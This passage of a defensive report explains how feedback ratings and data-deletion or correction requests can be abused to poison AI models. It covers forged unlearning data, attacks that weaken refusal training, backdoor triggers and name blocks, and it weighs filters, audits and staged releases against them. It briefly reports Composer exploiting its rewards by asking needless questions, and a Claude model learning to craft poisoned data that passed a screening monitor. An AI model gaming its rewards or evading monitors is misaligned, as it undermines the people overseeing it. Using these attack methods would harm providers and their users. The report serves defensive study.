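so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. Composer also learned to exploit its rewards, for example by asking unnecessary questions to put off edits that users might reject. There is no report of anyone attacking this system. Frequent updates would let an attacker see the results of an attempt within hours and try again, although the company says that the signal is noisy enough to require large batches, which should make a handful of dishonest reactions harder to notice in the model's behaviour.

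### Organised abuse of feedback

People have attacked other kinds of feedback systems on a large scale. Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He counts at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but does not say how much spam got through. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan also left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the rating of CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores.

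Spammers had a clear financial reason to corrupt the filter, and they could check whether it worked by sending themselves an email. The reward for changing a chatbot's answers has become clearer now that people ask chatbots which product to buy, since companies already pay for better positions in search results. There is no public record of a comparable campaign against a chatbot's ratings. This is only mildly reassuring, because a provider might not notice a small campaign and would have little reason to announce one.

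### Limiting what one rater can do

Bursztein recommends capping the number of training examples from each user, or giving each further example less weight. Suppose a provider counts a user's first rating in full, the second as a half, the third as a third, and so on. An attacker's total influence then depends on how many accounts cast the 200 votes:

| Accounts | Votes from each | Total weight |
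|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 58.6 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 |

The rule works very well against one account but is useless against 200, so its value depends on how hard it is to create or buy accounts. Bursztein notes that limits of this kind have helped to create a black market in accounts. A provider also has to apply the rule while it still knows who cast each vote. Anthropic, for example, would have to weight the ratings before removing users' IDs from them.

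A reputation system makes extra accounts less useful to an attacker. Sun and colleagues suggest excluding feedback from suspicious users and training a model on feedback from trusted accounts, such as verified ones, to spot unusual feedback. They expect determined attackers to get around this by buying or borrowing established accounts, but at a higher cost. They didn't test the idea, and it could exclude feedback from honest newcomers and from people whose questions differ from those of the trusted group.

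Detecting malicious feedback from its content alone worked badly in their tests of three detectors from earlier research on poisoned data. The most sensitive flagged at most 55% of the malicious material and about 46% of the clean material, so it did little better than chance. Another discarded 35% of the feedback when none of it was malicious.

The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* has a more specific weakness, because the false statement comes from the attacker's prompt. An answer that the user dictated shows a provider little about what its model would otherwise say, so the provider could discard ratings on such answers. To identify them, it could compare the probability of the rated answer with and without the user's extra instructions. If an answer has a probability of 50% with them and 0.1% when the model gets only the plain question, the instructions made it 500 times as likely. This test could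 also flag translations, summaries and role-play, which depend heavily on what the user supplies. Instead of discarding ratings on flagged answers, the provider could use them to judge style and leave them out when training on facts. Nobody seems to have published a test of this filter against an attacker who tries to evade it.

Bursztein also recommends against letting feedback directly trigger consequences. For a chatbot, this would mean using a thumbs-down to find a bad answer and getting the better answer from someone other than the voter. Google's human reviewers already do something like this. This approach removes most of the attacker's control over what the model learns, but it costs far more than counting votes. A cheaper compromise would be to review only claims that suddenly attract many similar ratings, and to add trusted examples on those subjects.

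### Whether a model can recognise good feedback

Human review is expensive, so providers may want another model to decide which feedback to trust. That decision is difficult even when nobody is attacking. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two large collections of real conversations and found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Some users were praising the model for complying with requests that it should have refused. A provider that reinforced every praised answer could therefore weaken its model's refusal training. Using the content of complaints to write better training answers improved a model's performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

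Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, are more optimistic about the feedback and less so about the models judging it. They inserted errors into good answers and collected real answers that users had complained about. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised each answer with and without seeing the feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions. The last column of the table covers only cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, so the judge should always have preferred that revision.

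| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, Gemini | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Inserted errors, Qwen | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped every time, but the judge often failed to recognise the improvement. The figures for real complaints are less certain than they look because another model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and on those complaints it agreed with human annotators only slightly more often than chance. The judge could also declare a tie, so 34% does not mean that it chose the worse answer in all the other cases.

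On the inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions correctly 87.7% of the time for problems that it could fix without help, and 72.2% of the time for problems that it could fix only with feedback. Models seem to be worse at judging corrections that they could not have made themselves. A provider that used such a judge to filter ratings would tend to lose the feedback that could teach its model the most.

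Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not test malicious feedback, but their result suggests that a filter of this kind would be weakest against claims the judge cannot easily check from its own knowledge. A judge can reject a false claim about the boiling point of water, but it has much less basis for judging reports from several accounts that a small company has a new director, which may be true. For claims like that, a provider would do better to look for an independent source than to ask a second model.

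## Checking requests before acting on them

A provider that wants independent evidence before trusting a rating can be just as careful with deletion and correction requests by checking who is asking, whether the data is about them, whether it was in the training set, and whether the content fits the stated reason. Each check stops some attacks but also blocks some honest people, and European law limits when a provider may refuse. A provider can protect itself against forged data more effectively than with any of these checks if it finds its own copy of the data and never trains on the file the requester sent.

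### What European law allows

Article 12 of the GDPR, in *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*, requires organisations to act free of charge on people's requests to delete, correct or see their own data. If a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", the organisation may charge a reasonable fee or refuse, but it has to prove that the request is unfounded or excessive. If it has reasonable doubts about the requester's identity, it can ask for more information. The deadline is one month, which organisations can extend by two months for complex requests, according to ISW Legal's *Article 12 Transparent information and modalities*. This leaves plenty of time for automatic checks and enough for a person to look at suspicious cases.

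The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (March 2026) gives providers some help. A man living in Austria had signed up for a German optician's newsletter and asked 13 days later to see his data. The company refused, citing reports that he did this systematically to claim compensation, and he claimed at least €1,000. The court held that even a first request can be excessive if the organisation shows that the person made it only to create grounds for compensation. Public evidence of many similar requests and claims can help show this. HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive* concludes that intent matters more than the number of requests.

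The case was about access to data, but the same paragraph of Article 12 applies to deletion and correction. A provider that could show someone wanted to sabotage its model would presumably have good grounds to refuse. This would be hard to show if a first-time attacker sent one well-made request, but dozens of near-identical requests from linked accounts might be enough evidence.

Legally, a provider can reject a requester's file without refusing the request, because Article 12 does not oblige it to run an unlearning algorithm on whatever text or image arrives. The provider can delete its own copy of the data and leave the requester's file out of training altogether. It could also just block the data in the model's answers, though it is less clear that this satisfies the right to erasure.

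### Who is asking

An impostor could remove true information about a rival or a politician, or submit a false correction in their name. *GDPArrrrr* (2019), by James Pavur and Casey Knerr, showed how easily impersonation can work. With Knerr's consent, Pavur wrote to 150 organisations in her name and asked for her data. About a quarter of those that held any sent it without checking who he was, and a few misread the letter and said they had deleted her data. The experiment did not involve AI models, and it took place soon after the GDPR came into force, so practice may have improved since.

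Providers can be fined for demanding too much proof of identity. Mondaq's *The new guidelines on data access requests* reports fines of €240,000 in Spain and €525,000 in the Netherlands for this. According to Timelex's *All you need to know about the right of access*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises organisations that check an identity card to record the check but not keep a copy. This protects the requester, but it leaves the provider with less evidence if it later suspects that one person sent requests under several names.

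A login is usually enough to verify a request about a user's own conversations. People who never had an account need some other proof, and requiring it will block some of them, such as people without identity papers or pseudonymous writers who don't want to reveal their real names.

An identity check does not stop an attacker who is willing to use their real name. Contributors who plant data and later withdraw it would pass, because they are asking to delete their own data. But the check makes it harder to spread an attack over many accounts, which helps against attacks that need dozens or hundreds of examples.

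### Whether the data is theirs

The right to erasure covers only personal data about the requester. This rules out most attempts to delete influential training examples that belong to other people. It should also stop someone from weakening a model's refusal training by requesting the deletion of a list of chatbot refusals, because a standard refusal contains no information about anyone.

If the refusals come from the requester's own chats, the requester has a good claim to have those chats deleted. The provider can meet that claim by deleting the stored chats. If the attacker collected the refusals last week, long after training ended, the provider has no reason to unlearn them from the current model.

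Song and colleagues, who carried out the attack on refusal training, also tested it against a provider that filters requests. In one version, they mixed refusals with invented names, email addresses and phone numbers, and the provider's filter accepted any text that contained personal details without comparing them with the requester's. A provider that compared them would have noticed that one person was asking to delete hundreds of texts about strangers. To pass that check, an attacker would have to tie every text to their own verified identity, which would make the request look odd and the attacker easy to trace.

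Ownership is harder to establish for data from the web. Many people share a name, a group photograph shows several people who may disagree about deleting it, and parents or lawyers may have authority to act for someone else. Strict checks would turn some of these people away, but without them an attacker could delete information about someone with the same name.

### Whether the data was in the training set

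A provider can store a cryptographic hash of every training file and accept only requests that include an exact copy of one. This stops every forged image, because changing a single pixel changes the hash. But it also blocks honest people who no longer have the original file. Their copies may not match, because websites and messaging apps often compress images, and text copied from a web page may lose its formatting.

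Huang and colleagues therefore tested six looser checks on 100 images from CIFAR-10. Four used perceptual hashes, which are short codes designed to stay similar when an image changes slightly. One compared features extracted by a neural network, and the last compared the images pixel by pixel. Under each check, the provider would reject a submitted image that was too far from the stored originals. To imitate honest requests, the team re-saved the originals as JPEGs at various quality settings, which loses some detail.

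The team scored each check by the chance that a random forged image is further from the originals than a random honest copy, so a perfect check scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. When the attacker could alter the images freely, most of the checks scored above 0.7. Keeping the alterations small made the attack only slightly less damaging, but the scores then often fell well below 0.5. In those cases the forged images were closer to the originals than the honest copies were, so any threshold loose enough to accept the honest copies would also admit most of the forgeries. The comparison based on a neural network, which had worked very well against the free alterations, became the weakest of the six.

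These checks fail because they measure how much an image has changed, while the damage depends mostly on how it has changed. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Suppose that compression changes each number by 5. The distance between the original and the honest copy is then

$$\sqrt{3072 \times 5^2} \approx 277$$

and the provider has to set its threshold at least that high. An attacker who changes each number by 2 produces a distance of only 111 and passes easily. Compression makes its changes without regard to the model, so their effects on the update probably tend to cancel out. The attacker picks each change so that the effects add up.

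### Why membership inference is weak proof

A provider that kept neither copies nor hashes of its training data could test how the model responds to the submitted data. Models tend to give training examples a higher probability than similar examples they never saw. Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether an example was in the training set. Researchers mostly use it to measure privacy leaks, and it is poor evidence for or against a deletion request.

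One problem is that a model can assign a high probability to data it was never trained on, such as a typical photograph of a horse or a common phrase, because the data resembles many training examples. The opposite error blocks honest requesters. A language model trained on someone's address only once, among trillions of words, may respond to it almost exactly as it would to an invented address.

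An attacker can also exploit the test's mistakes. If the test wrongly accepts 1% of unseen examples, someone who can run a similar test on 10,000 of them will find about 100 that pass. That is as many as the largest forget set in Huang and colleagues' image experiments, although these examples would also have to be harmful.

High confidence doesn't make an example safe to unlearn either. In the two-dimensional example, the classifier started with the weights $(1,1)$ and gave the forged point $(3,-3)$ even odds, so a membership test would probably have rejected it. Now take the forged point $(30,-27)$. Its score is 3, so the classifier gives it a 95% probability of being positive, compared with 73% for the genuine point $(1,0)$. The forged point therefore looks more like training data than the genuine one does. One step of gradient ascent on it gives

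$$w' = (1,1) - 0.0474\,(30,-27) \approx (-0.42,\ 2.28)$$

and the classifier again gets both $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ wrong. The provider could reject such a large point, but the subtly altered images show that harmful data doesn't have to look extreme.

Even a correct result would establish only that the data was in the training set. It would not show who the data belongs to.

### Using the provider's own copy

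Huang and colleagues propose a protocol in which the provider searches its stored images for the closest match to the submitted file and unlearns that match instead. The provider then doesn't have to decide how much alteration to accept. The attacker's altered pixels can affect the weights only by changing which image the search finds.

This stops forged images, invented facts, and contributors who alter their own data before asking for its deletion. It also helps honest people, because a compressed copy should still lead to the right original.

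The provider still needs a rule for when nothing matches. Every image has a closest match, so without such a rule, a request about a photograph that was never in the training set would delete somebody else's. The rule brings back a threshold, but if the provider wrongly accepts a match, the model now loses a genuine example, which is usually far less damaging than an update based on a forged one. The provider can reduce these mistakes by checking ownership of the copy it found instead of the file it received.

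When checking a request to delete text from a language model's training data, the provider should also exclude its own safety data from the search for matches, since outsiders have no claim to it. Otherwise, if someone submits chatbot refusals, the closest matches may be the provider's own examples for refusal training. Unlearning those would make the model less likely to refuse, which is what an attacker would want.

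The protocol does not stop harmful selections of genuine data or clean deletions that activate a backdoor, because both use real training examples. It also requires the provider to keep its training data searchable for as long as it accepts requests, which is expensive and hard to reconcile with privacy rules against keeping personal data longer than necessary.

*Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible compromise for image models. The provider combines the features of each person's images into a single prototype and stores it in a separate memory that the model consults. When someone asks to be forgotten, the provider deletes that person's prototype and briefly retrains the model on one sample for that person plus the data that should stay. Once the memory was in place, this process was up to 54.8 times as fast as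 retraining from scratch.

The provider no longer needs all of the person's original images, but the prototypes raise their own privacy concerns. Fan and colleagues treat them as sensitive because they come from people's images, and acknowledge that deleting a prototype doesn't remove everything the weights contain about that person. Forged data could also become a problem again. If the requester supplied the one sample, an attacker would have some influence over the update, so the provider would need to take the sample from its own files.

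### Whether the content fits the reason

In Song and colleagues' study, the provider that filters requests accepts personal details, fake news and copyrighted text as reasons for deletion. The filter for each reason passes a text if it finds that kind of content. The disguised texts contained such content mixed with refusals, so between 96.9% and 100% of them passed. More advanced filters hardly helped. One based on GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, passed every text disguised with personal details, and a set of fixed rules passed 99%. These filters could all confirm the stated reason but could not detect what else the text contained.

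OpenAI's fine-tuning service seems to have had the opposite weakness. Its checks rejected three kinds of known harmful training data that the team uploaded for comparison, but accepted the refusals, which were polite apologies that a check for dangerous content is unlikely to flag.

The team then trained a classifier to recognise refusals. They trained an improved version with additional examples that mixed refusals with fake news about COVID-19, which did not appear in the test data. The table shows the results for texts based on Llama's refusals.

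| Malicious texts | Passed the original filters | Caught by the first classifier | Caught by the improved classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | Not reported | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed with personal details | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Mixed with more varied personal details | Not reported | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Mixed with fake news | 99.6% | 71.5% | 84.7% |
| Mixed with copyrighted text | 96.9% | 70.1% | 89.2% |

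The improved classifier caught 92.7% of malicious texts on average. It did better on GPT-4o's refusals, catching at least 97.7% of each kind. GPT-4o words its refusals more uniformly, with 56 different versions among 517, compared with Llama's 345 among 509. The texts that remained after filtering raised GPT-4o's harmful-response rate only from 7.7% to 8.7%.

Song and colleagues don't report how often the classifier flags honest requests. They trained it to tell refusals from encyclopedia summaries and, in the improved version, from fake news, but real deletion requests may look quite different. For example, someone may well ask to delete an embarrassing conversation about their health in which the model apologised and declined to give advice, and the classifier could easily mistake this request for an attack.

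### How many honest requests a filter would stop

The false-positive rate is important because malicious requests are probably rare. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is malicious, and that the classifier wrongly flags 2% of honest requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would flag about

$$999 \times 0.02 \approx 20$$

honest ones, and it would probably catch the malicious one. The provider would therefore stop about 20 legitimate requests for each malicious one, and only about 5% of the flagged requests would be malicious. To bring the ratio down to one to one, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%.

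Under the GDPR, such a flag would be far from enough to justify a refusal, because the provider has to prove that the request is unfounded or excessive. But the provider could use it to decide which requests a person should read. If OpenAI had applied this filter to all of the roughly 752,000 deletion requests it received in 2024, a 2% false-positive rate would have meant about 15,000 extra reviews, or 41 a day, which a company of that size could manage. The real number would probably be much lower, since many requests were probably about account data and would not need the check.

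The provider can improve the odds by judging all the texts in a request together. Suppose a request contains 50 texts, the classifier wrongly flags each honest text 2% of the time, and the provider stops the request only if the classifier flags at least five of them. If the errors are independent, the provider would stop about 0.3% of honest requests, or about three honest requests for each malicious one. It would still catch practically every malicious request, even at the improved classifier's lowest recall of 84.7%.

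Real errors would not be independent, since a person with one chat full of apologies probably has several. An attacker could also split the texts across many accounts to stay below the limit. Identity checks would make that harder, and the provider could count flagged texts across all recent requests as well as within each one.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that a Claude model allowed to practise against a data-screening monitor eventually wrote training data that passed the monitor and still misaligned a small research model. A provider can limit how often someone resubmits a request, but it can't keep its decisions entirely secret, because the GDPR requires it to give reasons when it refuses one.

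False corrections are harder to catch than malicious deletions because they can pass all four checks. A company director could prove their identity and dispute a model output stating that they were dismissed for fraud. The statement is about them, it came from a newspaper article in the training data, and inaccuracy is a valid reason for a correction. The provider still needs a source other than the director to find out whether the statement is true. Requiring one will delay or block honest people whose correction isn't yet on the public record, such as someone who has just changed their name.

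### Requests that contain only a name

*From Anchors to Supervision* (April 2026) proposes that providers accept only a name or short description and build the forget set by querying their own model, which leaves a requester almost nothing to forge.

The system first asks the model about the named person ten times. It then scores each related person, place or work $v$ by how often it comes up:

$$s(v) = \frac{\text{number of answers that mention } v}{\text{number of answers}}$$

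An album that appears in three of the ten answers scores 0.3. In tests on real celebrities, the system kept every item that scored at least 0.2, then queried the model about the person again in connection with each one. This produces a network of associations, with stronger links between items that the model often mentions together. The system follows the stronger links to write questions whose answer is the named person, and these questions become the forget set. It also writes questions about related people, which the provider can use as examples to retain.

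Some of the generated facts are bound to be wrong, but the results of unlearning hardly changed when the researchers varied the share of correct statements in the forget set from 0% to 100%. The bigger risk is that the system misses facts. For example, it failed to recover the parents' occupations for TOFU's fictional authors.

The amount of questioning seems manageable. Each celebrity took about 88 rounds on average, with up to ten questions per round, and the fictional authors took about 14 rounds.

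A dishonest requester can no longer choose the text, but can still choose the target, such as a competitor, a critic or a political opponent. The system would then find and remove the model's information about that target more thoroughly than the requester could have alone. The provider therefore has to be very sure that the requester is the named person or acts for them. The paper's introduction mentions the need to verify authorisation, but its experiments did not include a requester who names someone else.

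Even a person who truthfully identifies themselves could do some damage. Unlearning a celebrity also reduced the model's knowledge of related people and subjects, so someone who asked to be forgotten could weaken its knowledge of a former business partner. General knowledge declined too. Averaged over eight celebrities, Llama 2's score on a trivia test fell from 0.41 to 0.17 with negative preference optimisation and to 0.30 with plain gradient ascent.

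Thoroughly unlearning a famous person seems to damage a lot of other knowledge, whoever writes the forget set, so the name-only design probably did not cause these losses. A forget set based on Wikipedia lowered the trivia score to 0.15 under negative preference optimisation. The benchmark's own forget set left the score at 0.41, but it also removed much less of the targeted knowledge.

A provider that kept its training data could combine the two approaches. It would take only a name from the requester, search its stored text for passages about that person, and unlearn those passages. This should work best for private individuals, because they appear in few documents and questioning the model may produce too little about them. The provider would still have to distinguish between people who share a name and test whether the update damaged the model's answers about anyone else.

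## Limiting and auditing the changes a request makes

Some harmful requests would pass even a careful review. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who tries to make a model lose its knowledge of a brand or a group of people without naming the target in any request. The attacker looks for other names that the model represents internally in a similar way and asks the provider to delete those. These names need not have any obvious connection with the target, so neither a reviewer nor a request classifier would flag them.

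In tests on an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, these deletions lowered the models' knowledge of the target by an average of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the same number of random names lowered it by 0.05. One damaged model answered "What is Nintendo?" by repeating the word "known". The attacker could choose from 100,000 names, while a real person can usually delete only data about themselves. But in one set of tests on Llama, a single well-chosen name lowered the target's score by 0.117, so an honest request could occasionally do similar damage.

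### Smaller updates

A provider can limit how far one request moves the weights. If the unlearning algorithm proposes an update $u$, the provider applies

$$u' = u\,\min\left(1, \frac{c}{\|u\|}\right)$$

which shortens any update longer than $c$. In the two-dimensional example, the honest deletion of $(1,0)$ moved the weights by 0.27, and the forged deletion of $(3,-3)$ moved them by 2.12. With $c = 0.3$, the honest deletion would go through in full. The forged one would move the weights only to about $(0.79, 1.21)$, where the classifier still gets both test points right.

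The attacker could send the forged request again, and the fifth copy would make the classifier fail. The provider therefore also needs to limit the total change each verified person can cause. If each person can move the weights by at most $c$ in total, $m$ people working together can move them by at most $mc$. Limiting the number of examples per person has a similar effect. Song and colleagues weakened refusals with 50 examples, and under a limit of ten per person, an attacker would need five identities to submit that many.

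These limits also make some honest deletion requests less effective. If a person's data is unusual, it may have had a large effect on the model, and a small update would leave part of that effect in place. Li and colleagues found no strength of unlearning that deleted the names in the request while protecting the target. One pass through the forget set protected the target mainly because it deleted very little. The model's score fell by 0.066 for the target and 0.033 for the names in the request. After eight passes, it had fallen by 0.855 for the target and 0.800 for the names.

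SISA, the exact unlearning method that trains separate models on pieces of the data, can limit a requester's influence while still fully removing the deleted data. Suppose a provider splits its data into 21 pieces and puts everything from one contributor in the same piece. That contributor's deletions can then change only one of the 21 models' votes. If 12 models vote for the right answer and 9 for the wrong one, the right answer still wins 11 to 10 after one vote flips. To protect against adaptive requests, the provider would also need to add noise, as Gupta and colleagues do.

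*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* measured how splitting the data affects accuracy. With three pieces, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.6%, compared with 95.3% for a single model. Accuracy then fell steadily as random deletions removed up to 30% of the data, while a single retrained model lost very little. More pieces would give each contributor less influence, but each model would have less data to learn from. Shankar and colleagues judge that the computation would still be too much for a large language model.

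### Processing requests in batches

If a provider limits the length of each person's update to $c$ and averages 64 of them, no single person can move the weights by more than $c/64$ in one step. Averaging weakens honest requests just as much, so the provider has to take more steps to complete them, and each extra step repeats the attacker's contribution. This may partly explain why Song and colleagues' attack still worked when honest passages outnumbered malicious ones ten to one.

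Batching is more useful because it makes thorough testing practical. The provider can test one new model for the whole batch instead of 64. If the new model fails, the provider can go back to the old weights, apply half the batch and test again. If only one request is responsible, repeated halving finds it in six more runs. The search is harder if several requests cause the damage together, because each half may pass on its own. Honest requesters have to wait, but a weekly batch would fit easily within the GDPR's one-month deadline.

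### Scope-aware unlearning

Limits on size do nothing about where an update takes effect. In the attack with everyday words, those words become a cue for forgetting even in unrelated questions. Ren and colleagues designed scope-aware unlearning to prevent this. At each training step, the provider joins a prompt $x_f$ from the forget set to a prompt $x$ from the retain set, and trains the model to give the usual answer $y$ to the retained prompt:

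$$L_{SU}(\theta) = L_u(\theta) + \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r,\; x_f\in D_f}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_f \oplus x)\big]$$

Here $L_u$ is any ordinary unlearning objective, $\oplus$ joins the two prompts, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the new term. A provider making a model unlearn *Watermelon on the Moon* would also train it to answer a question about the Eiffel Tower when the same prompt asks about the book. The provider does not need to know which words the attacker chose.

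The table gives scores after each model had unlearned 10% of the TOFU data. The last two columns show how much of the deleted answers the model still reproduced after the attack, so lower is better.

| Model and unlearning method | Prompts with the chosen words, honest request | The same, attack | The same, attack with scope term | Deleted answers, no scope term | Deleted answers, scope term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
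| Llama, gradient ascent with retain term | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.684 | 0.008 | 0.199 |
| Llama, negative preference optimisation | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.734 | 0.225 | 0.256 |
| Llama, "I don't know" | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.596 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Mistral, gradient ascent with retain term | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.216 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Mistral, negative preference optimisation | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.198 | 0.068 | 0.007 |
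| Mistral, "I don't know" | 0.437 | 0.192 | 0.373 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

The scope term undid the attack completely on Llama and recovered between a third and three-quarters of the loss on Mistral. However, it sometimes made the requested deletion less effective. With gradient ascent, Llama reproduced about a fifth of the deleted answers when the term was added, up from almost none. The term also sometimes worsened the model for other users. Mistral's score on ordinary prompts fell from 0.584 to 0.438 under negative preference optimisation, and from 0.515 to 0.455 when it learned to answer "I don't know".

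Ren and colleagues did not test the method against requests that target refusals. It would probably not help much against them unless the retain set included harmful prompts paired with refusals.

### Replacing what a deletion removes

A provider can also try to repair the model after the update. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* proposes "healing", in which the provider keeps some of its data out of training as a reserve. When someone deletes an image, the provider finds the most similar image in the reserve, then trains the unlearned model on this substitute and the remaining data.

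The researchers tested healing on image classifiers after deleting 25 images from one class, with 30% of the data held in reserve. One approximate unlearning method cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 66.8%. Three passes of healing raised it to 91.4%, compared with 91.0% for a model retrained without the 25 images. Most of this recovery probably came from further training on the remaining data. After a different unlearning method, training without any substitutes gave the best result, 91.2%.

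A harder deletion cut accuracy on handwritten digits to 11.7%. Five passes with similar substitutes raised it to 87.7%, but five with random substitutes raised it to 92.7%. Similar substitutes did better in the other three comparisons, by 0.3 to 9 points. Careful matching therefore probably doesn't help a provider enough to justify the reserve. Holding back 30% of the data also lowers accuracy. In a separate test, a CIFAR-10 model scored 95.3% when trained on all the data and 91.5% when trained on 70% of it.

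Healing also works against the purpose of deletion, as the paper acknowledges, because a similar example restores some of what the model learned from the deleted one. If someone asks a provider to delete a photograph of their face, the closest image in the reserve may well be another photograph of them. The provider would have to search the reserve for that person's data before healing the model.

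Li and colleagues met the same conflict when they restored knowledge that a deletion had damaged. Let $g_V$ be the gradient for restoring the damaged knowledge and $g_U$ the gradient for reviving the deleted names. Their method subtracts the part of $g_V$ that would also revive the names:

$$g_V' = g_V - \max\left(0, \frac{g_V\cdot g_U}{\|g_U\|^2}\right) g_U$$

If $g_V = (2,1)$ and $g_U = (1,0)$, the repair uses $(0,1)$, the part of $g_V$ perpendicular to $g_U$. If the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, this part is zero and no repair is possible. In one test on Llama, the repair raised the score for the damaged targets from 0.485 to 0.740, close to the original 0.842. But it also raised the score for the deleted names from 0.294 to 0.585, which undid more than half of the deletion. The side effect was much smaller on Qwen, where the score for the deleted names never rose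 by more than 0.075.

### Blocking answers instead of changing weights

A provider can avoid these trade-offs by leaving the weights alone and blocking certain text in the model's answers. A malicious request then can't weaken refusal training or activate a backdoor, and the provider can lift the block at any time. But the data stays in the weights, so a block protects the requester less than deletion would, and not at all once someone has downloaded the model.

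Blocking a name can itself disrupt a service. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped mid-answer with an error message. Users soon found that several other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had been to prison, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a scandal. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and it removed that block within days. It has not published a list of blocked names, so outsiders can't easily tell how many of the others remain.

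The blocks affected everyone who shared one of these names and gave other people a way to interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image containing a barely visible blocked name could end a session. A website owner could also have stopped ChatGPT from summarising a page by putting a blocked name on it. An attacker who persuaded a provider to block a common name or the name of a product could interrupt many more users' sessions. There is no public evidence that anyone has obtained a block for this purpose.

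A narrower block would do less harm. The provider could block the disputed claim instead of the name, leave out the blocked text instead of ending the answer, and ignore names that the user or a web page supplied. Each of these changes makes the block easier to get around, because the model can express the same claim in many ways. For a false statement about one person, the provider might reasonably accept that risk.

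A visible refusal also shows that there is something to find. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to refuse questions about deleted facts. By looking for unusual refusals, an attacker identified the deleted person or organisation every time and reconstructed up to 95% of the deleted questions. The attacker knew the kinds of questions and names in the rest of the data. Au and colleagues did not test output filters, but a filter that always gives the same error message would probably be even easier to detect. A provider could reduce this risk by returning the answer the model would give about someone absent from its training data.

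### Comparing the old and new models

When a provider changes the weights, it can update a copy and audit it before any user sees the new model, comparing the old and new models on the same questions. General ability tests are the easiest part of the audit, but many attacks barely affect the scores. The provider therefore also has to compare how often the two models refuse harmful prompts, and check facts that the update might have damaged.

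Choosing those facts is difficult because the damage can spread to subjects that look unrelated. Li and colleagues compare the model's internal activity for the two names in each pair. They flag the pair if the rescaled similarity in any layer reaches 0.9, where the maximum is 1. The flagged pairs had almost no spelling in common and were only moderately similar in meaning, so a provider that tested only obvious neighbours would miss many of them.

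The team also tested a simpler audit, which looked for a large drop in the quality of the model's answers. With one question per name, it missed 25% to 35% of the names that the internal comparison had flagged; with three, it missed 5% to 18%. The update may not have damaged the model's answers about some of the missed names, since the internal comparison measures risk before the update. Even so, asking three questions instead of one improves the audit with little extra effort.

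Triggers are the hardest thing to test for. A provider can check words that appear unusually often in the request or in the requester's earlier contributions, and run a backdoor scanner after each deletion as well as before the first release. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, the provider could test each piece as a trigger, but it could not test all 10 billion ordered pairs.

### How many test prompts are enough

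Suppose that the old model gives harmful answers to 2% of test prompts, and the provider wants to notice a rise to 5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. With a separate random sample of prompts for each model, the number it needs per model is about

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.645\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

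where $p_1 = 0.02$, $p_2 = 0.05$ and $\bar p = 0.035$ is their average. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. This gives

$$n \approx \frac{(0.428 + 0.218)^2}{0.03^2} \approx 463$$

The provider would expect about 9 harmful answers from the old model and 23 from the new one. With the 300 prompts that Song and colleagues used, it would miss this increase more than a third of the time. Their attacks caused much larger increases, though. About 30 prompts per model would usually be enough to detect the smallest increase they measured on Llama, from 7.3% to 32%.

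The provider can save effort by giving both models the same prompts and counting only those where the result changed. If every change were for the worse, about 225 prompts would be enough. But models' answers vary somewhat from run to run, so some changes will be improvements and the provider will need more prompts.

With only an overall score, a provider needs far more prompts to notice an increase in one kind of harm. If the rate rises from 2% to 5% in one of ten equally large categories, the overall rate rises only to 2.3%. The provider would need about 29,000 prompts per model to detect that, compared with 4,630 in total if it tested each category separately with 463. But ten separate tests produce more false alarms than one. Even a single test would raise about 18 a year if the provider ran it daily. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would cut that to about four, but the test would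 then need roughly 750 prompts per model.

### Releasing in stages

After the audit, the provider can give the new model to a small share of users and watch for complaints before releasing it to everyone. This helps with problems that many people encounter, but it is much less useful against a trigger. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a trial with 100,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of including it. An attacker can also wait until the trial ends before using the trigger.

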